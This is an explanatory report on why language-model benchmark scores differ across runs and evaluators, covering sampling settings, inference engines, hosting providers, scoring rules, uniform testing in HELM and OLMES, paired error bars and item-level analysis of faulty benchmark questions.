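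Temperature has a smaller but considerable effect. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine small reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 moved scores by up to 15%. Changing top_p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up a chosen share of the total probability, moved them by up to 8%. Higher temperatures raised peak scores but made scores less stable.

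Developers use different settings for the same test. Hochlehnert and colleagues listed the settings used to test 21 open reasoning models on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7 and length limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Some developers ran the test once, while others averaged 64 runs.

The number of runs matters because sampling is random. Software generates its random choices from a starting number, called the seed, and a different seed produces a different set of answers. Across 20 seeds, the scores in this study had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on the two smallest tests. A single AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so one lucky answer can look like an improvement. The researchers recommend averaging scores over at least ten runs.

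A temperature of 0 removes much of this variation on short tasks. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B consistently refuses harmful requests. A single run at temperature 0 agreed with the combined result of five runs 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.

Setting the temperature to 0 may not make scores more consistent on long tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested models as agents, which use tools over many steps, and ran them ten times under identical settings. Results varied even at temperature 0. For one combination of model and surrounding software, the spread was larger at temperature 0 (1.2%) than at temperature 0.6 (0.7%).

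Outsiders often cannot fix the random seed. According to *ReasonBENCH* (2025), most of the providers it used, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, do not let customers set one. Even where a provider accepts a seed, changes to its systems can alter the output.

### The software and the service that run the model

An inference engine is the program that carries out a model's calculations. Different engines can give different outputs for the same model, even at temperature 0, because computers round numbers, and adding them in a different order gives slightly different results. When two tokens are almost equally probable, these small differences can change which one is chosen. The chosen token becomes part of the text used to predict the next one, so everything after it can change too.

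*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) measured the effect with five popular engines and a reference program. The model weights, prompts, temperature and hardware stayed the same, and requests ran one at a time. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst engines. The last two models are reasoning models, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

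| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |

Most gaps are a few points, and the two largest both involve the engine Ollama. Without Ollama, the gap of 16.6 points would be about five. Pape and colleagues traced the differences to default settings, which users can correct, and to small numerical differences from techniques that make engines faster.

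In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as with the reference program. The exception was GPQA Diamond with the engine LMDeploy. Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 35.9% to 33.3% with the reference program, but trailed it by 35.4% to 35.9% with LMDeploy, a difference of one question out of 198.

Individual answers changed much more than totals did. With Ollama, the DeepSeek model gave a different answer from the reference on 27% of the GSM8K problems.

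Settings within a single engine can also change a model's score. *Attention to Detail* (2026) tested five models with the engine vLLM. It varied the code that computes attention, one of a model's core operations, and whether vLLM reused earlier calculations when prompts began with the same text. These two settings shifted accuracy by margins comparable to the difference between a smaller and a larger model.

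Many evaluators send prompts to a company that hosts the model instead of running it themselves. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers and found that results differed between providers for every model. Some providers returned empty or incomplete answers. Others enforced a lower length limit than they advertised. One did not receive the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

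Epoch AI counted every remaining error as a wrong answer in this experiment, which it does not normally do. The results therefore measure the reliability of the services as well as the quality of the answers. The results still matter to independent evaluators, because people most want test results when a model is new, and the problems were worse with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the more established Qwen3.

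Even the interface an evaluator uses to send requests can change the score. Epoch AI cites the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point gap between its own interface and the common format that OpenAI introduced. The gap was on tau-bench, where the model has to help a simulated customer. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface.

Providers may also compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely (quantisation). In Verma's test, a 4-bit version of Qwen3-14B scored 0.7 points lower on MMLU, 0.6 points higher on GSM8K and 3.0 points lower on HumanEval, a programming test. The HumanEval drop was five problems out of 164, and a compressed version of Mistral-7B showed no loss. Compression probably mattered less here than the choice of engine did in the worst cases.

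### The scoring rule

To measure the effect of answer extraction alone, Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to GSM8K and scored it with three rules:

- Taking the last number in the answer gave 90.4%.
- Taking the number after a marker, four hash signs, gave 87.9%. This rule missed some correct answers in which the final number came later.
- Looking for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign gave 54.6%. This rule often picked up a number from the middle of the calculation.

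The text was identical in all three cases, so the 36-point spread had nothing to do with the model.

When a program fails to extract an answer from a model's response, it can be unclear whether the evaluator or the model is at fault. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), researchers told models to put the final answer in a marked box. Their program could not find an answer in 98% of the Korean responses from Google's Gemma-3-4B-It, compared with 13% of the English ones. The researchers counted these responses as wrong, partly because following instructions in Korean is itself an ability. This is reasonable for a test of how well a model follows instructions, but a reader who takes the score as a measure of knowledge would underestimate what the model knows.

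Some metrics have more than one definition. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It starts from the total loss L, which is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The evaluator divides L by the length of the text and takes the exponential:

perplexity per token = exp(L / number of tokens)

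perplexity per word = exp(L / number of words)

Batzner and colleagues calculated both for two models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

The loss is the same in both columns, but the per-word figure is higher because a text contains more tokens than words. The gap is larger for Llama-2 because it splits text into smaller pieces. The figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama-2 and 1.05 for OPT. Llama-2's perplexity is 50% lower than OPT's per token but only 28% lower per word. The per-word figure is fairer for comparing the models because it divides each model's loss by the same number of words. Papers on model compression often report only "perplexity", so a reader could compare a per-token result with a per-word one and mistake the difference for damage from compression.

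### Which effects have shrunk and which have grown

Prompt wording now affects strong models' scores on simple question-and-answer tests less than it used to. The swings of 50 points or more in 2022 and 2023 came from models that often failed to recognise the task in the prompt, and from scoring methods that could not handle unexpectedly phrased answers. Epoch AI's six-point range for gpt-oss and the results for GPT-5.5 on *CombEval* suggest that both problems have eased.

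Limits on output length now matter more. HELM could test MMLU with a limit of one token, while a reasoning model may need tens of thousands for one question. Relying on outside services has also added errors unrelated to the model's ability. For agents, the surrounding software now affects scores more than the wording of the question does. Epoch AI's analysis found that it made a difference of up to 15% on SWE-bench Verified.

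The evidence is mixed on whether the choice of inference engine affects reasoning models more than standard ones. Reasoning models write longer answers, which leaves more room for small differences to build up, and Pape and colleagues found that these models' output diverged from the reference earlier. But Qwen3 Thinking 30B had a smaller gap than the standard Qwen3 30B on GPQA Diamond and a larger one on LiveCodeBench. Most of these controlled experiments used open models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, because outsiders can run those themselves. The largest commercial models may be more stable or less so.

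Even a small effect can now change a ranking, because the leading models are often only two or three points apart. A five-point difference between engines would not have hidden LLaMA 65B's lead over GPT-NeoX, but it could easily reverse the order of two of today's leading models.

### What a configuration explains and what only raw outputs reveal

Publishing the complete configurations would have explained the LLaMA dispute without any new runs, because they would have shown that the prompts and scoring methods differed. Complete configurations would also reveal differences in example order, temperature or engine, a low length limit, or the use of perplexity per word. Developers have often withheld this information. In 2024, Interconnects' *Building on evaluation quicksand* described how OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google each used its own sensitive configuration and did not publish all the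 details. Its author had to rerun tests even on open models to find out how good they were.

Configurations show that two tests differed, but not how much each difference contributed to the gap in scores. Measuring that requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time. Configurations also cannot explain why two runs with the same settings gave different results, though repeated runs at least show how large such differences usually are.

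A configuration records what the evaluator requested, which may not be what happened. If a provider cuts answers off at a lower limit than the evaluator set, the configuration still shows the higher limit, and the problem is visible only in the incomplete answers. Readers also need the outputs to detect empty completions, which Batzner and colleagues found had caused some of the zeros in HELM's published results, and correct answers that the extraction program failed to recognise.

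A reader who has the raw outputs can correct some faults but not all of them. A better extraction rule can find correct answers that the program missed, but if the model reached the output limit before finishing an answer, someone has to repeat that item with a higher limit.

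## What does testing every model under the same conditions achieve?

When an evaluator gives every model the same items, prompts, settings and scoring rule, a gap between two scores can't come from differences in how people ran the tests. It can still come from chance, or from a prompt that suits one model better than another. Using the same items for every model makes it much easier to rule out chance. Researchers disagree about what to do when a prompt suits some models better.

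### What HELM and OLMES hold fixed

To compare language models rather than systems tuned for a single task, HELM applied every model in the same way. Two years later, *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) set stricter rules for multiple-choice tests.

| | HELM, 2022 | OLMES, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Up to 1,000 per scenario | All items, or a fixed sample of 1,000 from most larger benchmarks |
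| Solved examples | Five, which a program draws so that they cover the possible answers | Five, which the researchers picked by hand |
| Wording | Plain and generic | Exact text for each benchmark, down to single spaces |
| Format of multiple-choice questions | One format per scenario | Two formats for every model, keeping the better score |

HELM keeps its five examples fixed because someone with only five would have to reuse them, but this makes the result depend more on which examples the program happens to draw.

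*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* used plain prompts, although its team expected more elaborate ones to produce higher scores. The team wanted to encourage developers to build models that respond to ordinary language and don't need "model-specific incantations". It regarded a prompt as something a user happens to write, not something for the evaluator to perfect.

Gu and colleagues wrote the OLMES standard because published scores for the same model on the same test differed. On the science test ARC-Challenge, the Open LLM Leaderboard had Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B nearly tied, at 59.4% and 60.2%, while Meta reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Each source tested both models in the same way, and both sources used 25 solved examples. But the leaderboard scored each answer option separately, while Meta listed the options together, as in an exam.

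Neither format works for all models. Weak models score close to chance in the exam format because they have not yet learned to answer with a letter. The Allen Institute for AI's model OLMo 7B stayed at chance level on MMLU in the exam format for roughly the first 400 billion tokens of its training. Strong models score lower in the separate format. Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge in the exam format and 69.0% in the separate one.

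OLMES therefore tests each model in both formats and keeps the higher score. The models may be scored on different prompts, but the prompt is chosen by the same rule for every model. Keeping the higher score inflates results slightly when the two scores are close, because the difference between them is sometimes due to chance.

OLMES also puts a space before each answer option's letter, because many models treat a letter at the start of a line as a different token from the same letter after a space. With the space, the option's letter is the same token as the one the model has to give as its answer. OLMES compared four ways of correcting for answer length and chose one for each benchmark. On average, the chosen method was at most 1.1 points worse than the best one for each model.

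OLMES covered ten multiple-choice benchmarks and only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. It did not cover chat models or written solutions, so its original rules do not apply to most of the ways people now use language models.

A gap measured under rules like these supports only the conclusion that one model does better than another on items of this kind, with this prompt and these settings. It does not explain why. The HELM team cautioned that some models had needed far more computing power to train, and that some may have seen the test items during training. Equal test conditions do not remove either difference.

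### How shared items reduce the uncertainty

Suppose models A and B answer the same *n* items. For each item, let *d* be A's score minus B's score. The average of *d* is the gap between the models, and its standard error is

SE(gap) = sd(d) / √n,

where sd(d) is the standard deviation of the differences. In an invented example with 1,000 items, the results are as follows.

| Result | Items | d |
|---|---|---|
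| Both models right | 740 | 0 |
| Only A right | 60 | +1 |
| Only B right | 40 | −1 |
| Both models wrong | 160 | 0 |

Model A scores 80% and model B scores 78%, so the average of *d* is 0.02. The average of *d*² is 100/1,000 = 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.1 − 0.02² = 0.0996 and a standard deviation of 0.316. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.010, or 1.0 percentage point.

Someone who has only the two scores would have to treat them as independent and combine their separate standard errors:

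√(0.80 × 0.20/1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22/1,000) = 0.018, or 1.8 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0 to 4 points with the paired method and from −1.6 to 5.6 with the independent one. The paired result is borderline, and an exact test of whether a 60 to 40 split could be chance gives a p-value of 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The independent method would need about 3,300 items per model to match the paired method's precision.

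Pairing helps because models tend to find the same items easy or hard, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is positive when the models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. In the example, it removes about 70% of the variance. The 900 items on which the models agree do not show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 100.

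A reader cannot tell from the two scores alone how much the models agree. With scores of 80% and 78%, the paired standard error could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.0 points, depending on how many items only one model solved. The reader therefore needs the item-level data or a summary of the paired comparison. Miller recommends that evaluators publish the gap, its paired standard error and the correlation between the models' item scores.

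A paired comparison requires models to answer the same items, but not with the same prompts. If the prompts differ, the comparison still gives a precise gap between the models' scores, but that gap combines the effect of the model with the effect of the prompt.

Chance also enters when a model answers the same question differently on different attempts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated this variation from the variation due to the choice of items. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so two models that each solve about half of them must be far apart before the gap is statistically significant:

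| Method | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Independent scores, one answer per item | 11 points |
| Paired items, one answer per item | 8 points |
| Paired items, average of many answers per item | 2 to 4 points |

Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models across many tests. When both models in a pair answered the same items, the variation between repeated answers was usually larger than the variation due to the choice of items. In those cases, an evaluator can make the comparison much more precise by running each item several times.

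Even so, small tests cannot reliably detect small gaps between models. Under assumptions that Miller calls reasonable, an evaluator needs about 970 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points. With 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond, the smallest gap the evaluator could detect this reliably is 13.2 points with one answer per item and 7.5 points with ten.

The simple formulas also assume that the items are independent. In the reading test DROP, many questions concern the same passage, so one misreading may cause several wrong answers. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error of a DROP score tripled. For MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, it almost doubled.

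Rankings of many models also need a correction for the number of comparisons. Nine models form 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, a 5% significance threshold would produce about two false differences on average. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models with such a correction and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

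None of these calculations accounts for the choice of prompt. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

### HELM's reruns of MMLU

*Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) reports new results for 25 models and compares them with the developers' own. Mai and Liang gave every model the complete test, using the same five examples per subject and, with a few exceptions, the same prompts. The table shows eight of the models.

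| Model | Developer's score | HELM's score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8% | 84.6% | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 82.4% | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2% | 78.6% | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5% | 79.3% | −0.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.0% | 75.9% | −3.1 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5% | 73.5% | −5.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6% | 77.8% | +0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3% | 66.1% | +1.8 |

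Eleven of the 25 scores were within a point of the developer's figure, but some models changed places. Claude 2.1 was 0.9 points ahead of Mixtral 8x22B in the developers' figures but 4.3 points behind in HELM's. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so the standard error of each score is only about a third of a point, and chance cannot explain a reversal of this size. PaLM 2 also fell behind Llama 3 70B, by 0.7 points. Without a paired comparison, that gap is too small to show that Llama was better.

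All eight closed commercial models scored lower with HELM than their developers had reported, by three points on average, while 13 of the 17 models with openly available weights scored higher. The companies may have found prompts that raised their models' scores, or HELM's format may have suited these models poorly. The reruns cannot show which explanation is right, because many developers had not published enough detail for anyone to recreate their prompts.

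Mai and Liang also returned to Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4. When tested with the same method as GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% instead of 90.0%, below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

An outside team's score is not necessarily more accurate than the developer's. Google had reported 71.8% for the smaller Gemini Pro, and another research team had measured 65.2%. HELM's 70.0% was much closer to Google's figure than to the other team's.

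The reruns also showed that a completely uniform test was not possible. Anthropic's service rejected any prompt for Claude 2 that did not follow its own dialogue format, so the team had to change the prompt. The team also added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter" for Claude 3 because it answered in full sentences.

Shared tests can also create a lot of work for developers. Anthropic took part in HELM and in BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests from more than 450 contributors. Just installing BIG-bench took significant engineering work.

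### Weak baselines in reinforcement learning

Equal conditions matter just as much when researchers compare a model before and after additional training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and software rewards some of its answers, usually the correct ones. Several papers in 2025 reported that this training greatly improved mathematical reasoning, and some reported large gains even from random rewards.

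Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers of this kind. They compared each paper's baseline, the model's score before training, with figures from the model's developer or from the standardised tests of Hochlehnert and colleagues. In most of the papers, the baseline was too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured baseline.

For example, one paper reported that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, from a baseline of about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model without this training, which would reduce the gain to about six points. The training may mostly have taught the model to give its answers in the format the test expected, which a better prompt could have achieved without training.

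A weakness of this argument is that it compares scores from different set-ups. A better set-up might also have raised the trained model's score, preserving more of the gain. The papers' evidence was therefore too weak to establish how much the training had helped, but the re-examination did not prove that the training had failed. Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and the individual outputs behind their scores, so that others could settle such questions.

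Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several other trained models directly, using the same software and hardware. The OpenRS developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests over the small DeepSeek model they started from. In the standardised test, one OpenRS model averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the DeepSeek model. DeepScaleR, which started from the same DeepSeek model, did improve, to 37.0%.

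Reinforcement learning also worked better on models without earlier training in reasoning. A method called Oat-Zero raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500, although the version Qwen's developers trained to follow instructions scored 82.9%. The common test conditions removed some of the reported gains and confirmed others.

Testing two models in the same way cannot help if one of them was trained incorrectly. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, looked at papers on methods that blend reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked solutions. The papers had reported that blending the two worked better than the usual method of fine-tuning first and doing reinforcement learning afterwards.

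Two bugs in widely used training software had weakened the fine-tuned models that served as baselines. One made the software ignore most of the data in each training step. Fixing both raised a baseline's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. With reinforcement learning added, the usual method averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, ahead of the best published blended method at 53.2%. Limozin and colleagues retrained only two of the five blended methods and took the scores for the other three from the papers.

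### When equal conditions are unfair

The main objection to uniform testing is that the same prompt does not suit every model equally well. Any prompt will resemble the training material of some models more than others, so a model with a low score may do the task well when a user words the request slightly differently.

HELM's results on OpenBookQA show that the ranking of two models can depend on the test method, even when both models are tested the same way. OPT-175B and Anthropic-LM tie under the separate approach, but Anthropic-LM has a wide lead under the joint approach. A third method, which adjusts each answer's probability for how likely the answer is without the question, puts OPT-175B ahead by 58.6% to 55.8%. If each model gets the method that suits it best, Anthropic-LM leads by 11 points.

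The HELM team acknowledged doubts about whether uniform testing is fair and listed models that its procedure put at a disadvantage. It gave T0++ five solved examples, although the model's developers had designed it for prompts without any. Google had not designed T5 to learn from examples or follow instructions in a prompt.

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of prompt matters for newer models. They tested six models on seven benchmarks with a standard HELM prompt, which had no solved examples and did not ask for reasoning, and with four alternatives. Two of these used software to search for good examples or instructions. Using the best prompt for each model raised scores by about six points on average and changed the ranking on five of the seven benchmarks.

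| Benchmark | Model | Standard HELM prompt | Best prompt for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | o3 Mini | 77.1% | 78.4% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% | 80.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 81.1% | 90.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini | 34.0% | 34.7% |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.3% |

On MedCalc-Bench, o3 Mini scored far higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the standard prompt, but the two were about equal with suitable prompts. A likely reason is that o3 Mini reasons before it answers even if the prompt doesn't ask it to. The standard prompt gave the other models no opportunity to do this, so the models were tested under different conditions even though the prompt was the same.

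Underestimating a model can have serious consequences. A buyer may reject a model that would have worked well with one more sentence in the prompt. An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws, may conclude that a model lacks it when a determined user could bring it out.

The experiment also suggests that evaluators could have avoided most of the underestimation by using a better common prompt, without tuning prompts for each model. Asking every model to reason step by step raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%, and the search software added almost nothing to that. Some of the changes in ranking were within the margin of error, and choosing the best prompt by its test score makes the gains look slightly larger than they are.

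### Standard scores and best-effort scores

Whether a test should adapt to the model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. HELM's plain prompts show how models handle input that nobody has tuned for them. To learn how much a model can do, an evaluator has to try hard to elicit its best performance.

Evaluators can also combine the two approaches. Hochlehnert and colleagues kept the items, software, hardware and scoring the same, but used each model's own chat template and tuned the temperature for each model. They then kept each model's temperature the same across all benchmarks.

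HELM suggested that developers should state how to test their models and which uses they suit. This would prevent mistakes such as testing T0++ with examples in the prompt, which it was not designed for. But developers could then choose conditions that favour their own models, so an evaluator would still want results under the same conditions for every model.

Aali and colleagues recommend testing every model with several prompts. If all the models get the same set, each model's average score shows how well it performs across different wordings, and the range shows how much the wording matters. A lead that holds across all the prompts is more convincing than a lead on one. However, five prompts require five times as many runs as one.

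Publishing a standard score and a best-effort score for the same model shows how much the extra effort contributed. For example, Gemini Ultra's standard score on MMLU was 83.7% and its best-effort score was 90.0%, but a fair comparison with GPT-4 requires both scores for both models.

Best-effort scores can also reflect how much the evaluator spent. Sampling 32 responses per question, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, requires roughly 32 times as much generated text as sampling one. One solution is to give every model the same budget and let the evaluator spend it however suits each model. The budget should cover both finding a good prompt and running it. In the experiment by Aali and colleagues, each search cost less than $10, but the resulting prompts were more than 1,700 tokens longer than the standard one. Asking the model to reason step by step added only 164 tokens.

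A budget in tokens differs from a budget in money because models split text into tokens differently and their prices per token vary. A token limit stays the same over time but may favour a model that is expensive to run. A dollar limit is closer to what a buyer cares about, but the result becomes outdated when prices change.

| Type of score | What is the same for all models | Question it answers |
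|---|---|---|
| Standard | Items, prompt, settings and scoring | Which model does better with this particular input? |
| Average over several prompts | Items, set of prompts, settings and scoring | Which model copes better when users word their requests differently? |
| Best-effort | Items and scoring | What can this model do when someone works to get the most out of it? |
| Equal budget | Items, scoring and a limit on tokens or money | Which model achieves more for the same cost? |

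A best-effort score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better prompt. The score also depends on who ran the test, since developers know their own models well and have more reason to search for a good prompt for them than for a competitor's model. In the reinforcement-learning papers, researchers likewise had little incentive to get the highest possible score from the untrained model. Readers can judge whether the effort was equal only if the evaluator reports how many prompts and settings they tried for each model and how much they spent.

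## What do raw prompts and completions show that a score hides?

Two models can get the same score on the same test, under the same conditions, but fail on different items. The score does not show which items each model failed or what it answered. Outsiders can find out only if the evaluator publishes item-level data. Some of their discoveries have required only a record of which items each model got right, and others the prompts and completions.

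### The argument against averages

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, *Science*, 2023) argues that the averages commonly reported in AI research hide where a system fails, and that researchers rarely publish the results behind them.

One system classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The overall score also depends on the share of each group in the test. If the test contained only these two groups in equal numbers, the system would score 82%. With nine lighter-skinned men for every darker-skinned woman, it would score 96%.

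Outsiders can rarely do such a breakdown. Burnell and colleagues cite Gundersen and Kjensmo's 2018 analysis, which found that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. That figure predates today's language models, so it describes the research culture they came from rather than current practice.

The article recommends four changes:

1. Researchers should break results down by features that may affect performance, and explain how they calculated any averages.
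2. Benchmark designers should test specific abilities, vary the important features systematically and label each item with them.
3. Researchers should publish every recorded result for each system on each item, such as success or failure, response time and the steps the system took.
4. They should also publish information about each item, including its labels.

The failures described in the article take different kinds of data to detect. An AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists but missed some cancers that all six had found. A record of who was right on each case is enough to show this. Another system seemed to recognise ships and horses but relied on backgrounds and watermarks. Someone had to examine the images as well as the scores to discover this.

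Burnell and colleagues praised HELM for publishing its results item by item. Since then, researchers have reused those results and the outputs from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, so we can now check whether such data reveal as much about language models as Burnell and colleagues predicted.

### Which items separate strong models from weak ones?

One such analysis uses OpenEval, a public repository introduced in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*. It contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. For some of these items, OpenEval's creators calculated two statistics that designers of school and psychological tests have long used.

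The first is item difficulty, the mean score of all models on an item:

pᵢ = (sum of the models' scores on item *i*) / (number of models)

Despite the name, a higher value means an easier item. If 54 of 72 models answer correctly, the difficulty is 0.75.

The second is item discrimination, which measures how well an item separates strong models from weak ones. It is the correlation, across models, between the score on the item and the total score on all other items:

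rᵢ = corr(score on item *i*, total score on the other items)

The total excludes the item so that the item isn't correlated with itself. A value near 1 means models that do well on the rest of the test also get this item right. A value near 0 means a model's result on the item is a poor guide to its overall performance. If the value is negative, weaker models do better on the item than stronger ones, which often points to a fault.

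The OpenEval team compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a later version designed to be harder and less noisy. The table groups the items by difficulty.

| Mean score on the item | MMLU items | Average discrimination | MMLU-Pro items | Average discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
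| 0.8 to 1 | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

A quarter of the 567 MMLU items had a mean score below 0.2, which is lower than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. On average, these items did not separate strong models from weak ones. On one item with good discrimination (0.84), scores rose steadily with performance on the rest of the test, but on two others, models that did better on the rest of the test scored lower.

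MMLU-Pro had higher average discrimination in every group. The difference was statistically significant in three of the five groups, and the easiest group had only two MMLU items. But many MMLU-Pro items had already become easy. In the sample of 1,000 items, 373 had a mean score of at least 0.8, and the team left another 22 out of the table because every model scored the same on them.

The table's MMLU results cover 66 models from before November 2023, while its MMLU-Pro results cover 72 models from after June 2024. The difficulty figures are therefore not comparable, and the choice of models may also explain part of the improvement in discrimination. But the MMLU-Pro estimates were stable. When the team repeatedly drew new samples from 122 models, the new discrimination values had an average correlation of 0.97 with the original ones.

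Item scores were enough for this whole analysis, but they can't show why an item has negative discrimination. The answer key may be wrong, the question may be ambiguous, or the scoring program may have rejected correct answers.

### Finding faulty items

In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used item scores to find suspicious questions, then had people read those questions. The scores came from 40 to 91 models on nine benchmarks from HELM.

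Their method starts from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the difficulty of questions together. In the simplest version, model *m* has an ability θ and item *i* has a difficulty b. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θₘ − bᵢ)).

This curve is the one Ho and colleagues fitted to whole benchmarks, but it omits the slope parameter and applies to individual questions. When ability is one unit above difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 73%. Unlike the difficulty statistic above, b is higher for harder questions.

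If a single ability determines success on every item in a benchmark, models' results on each item should correlate positively with their results on the rest. Truong and colleagues ranked items by how badly they violated this and had experts review the 50 most suspicious from each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method led an expert to 16 faulty questions that an earlier review had missed.

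Reading the questions revealed very different causes:

- In a Thai exam, text-recognition software had apparently misread the Thai numeral for seven as the one for three. The correct answer was therefore no longer among the options.
- A safety test asked for a negative stereotype of a South Asian woman but used the slang word "bird" for her. Models that misunderstood the word and wrote about actual birds got better scores.
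- For a GSM8K question about the price of popsicles and ice cream, the scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

The first two faults are visible in the prompts, but the third is visible only in the completions. It was by far the most common fault in the GSM8K questions that Truong and colleagues checked most closely. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to review the first 100 questions along with examples of models' answers. People who inspected the same questions found about 30 invalid ones. In 93.3% of these, or about 28, the grading program had marked correct answers as wrong. About one question was ambiguous, and about one had a wrong answer key.

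From published item scores alone, readers could have seen that these 28 items were suspicious, but not why or what to repair. The fault was in HELM's scoring program, so rewriting the questions would not have helped, and another harness might have scored the same answers correctly.

The faults can also change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that in one comparison on GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score on the original benchmark but the second-highest on a version that an earlier team had revised.

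On tests where leading models score near 100%, faulty questions can account for most of the apparent errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) looked for faulty questions by checking where several language models disagreed with the answer key or with one another. On GSM8K and three other benchmarks, the share of faulty questions exceeded the error rate developers reported for leading models. A reader who sees only a score of 95% on such a test cannot tell whether the missing 5% comes from the model's mistakes or from faulty questions.

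### A reasoning test that sorted itself by answer

Even if each item has a correct answer, the test may not measure what its designers intended. The OpenEval team found a possible case in bABI Task 15, a test of simple deduction. A typical item states which animals fear which others and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The model has to combine two facts to find the answer.

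The team used item factor analysis, which looks for groups of items on which the same models tend to succeed or fail. If the task measured only deduction, the groups should have had nothing to do with which animal was the correct answer. Instead, the items formed three groups that closely followed the answers:

| Group | Number of items | Correct answers in the group |
|---|---|---|
| First | 452 | Mouse (225 items), cat (221) and wolf (6) |
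| Second | 329 | Wolf (326 items) and cat (3) |
| Third | 240 | Sheep (all 240 items) |

The paper gives the total as 1,000 items, but the figures in its table add up to 1,021, and it does not explain the difference. The discrepancy is too small to affect the pattern, since only nine items fall outside the main group for their answer.

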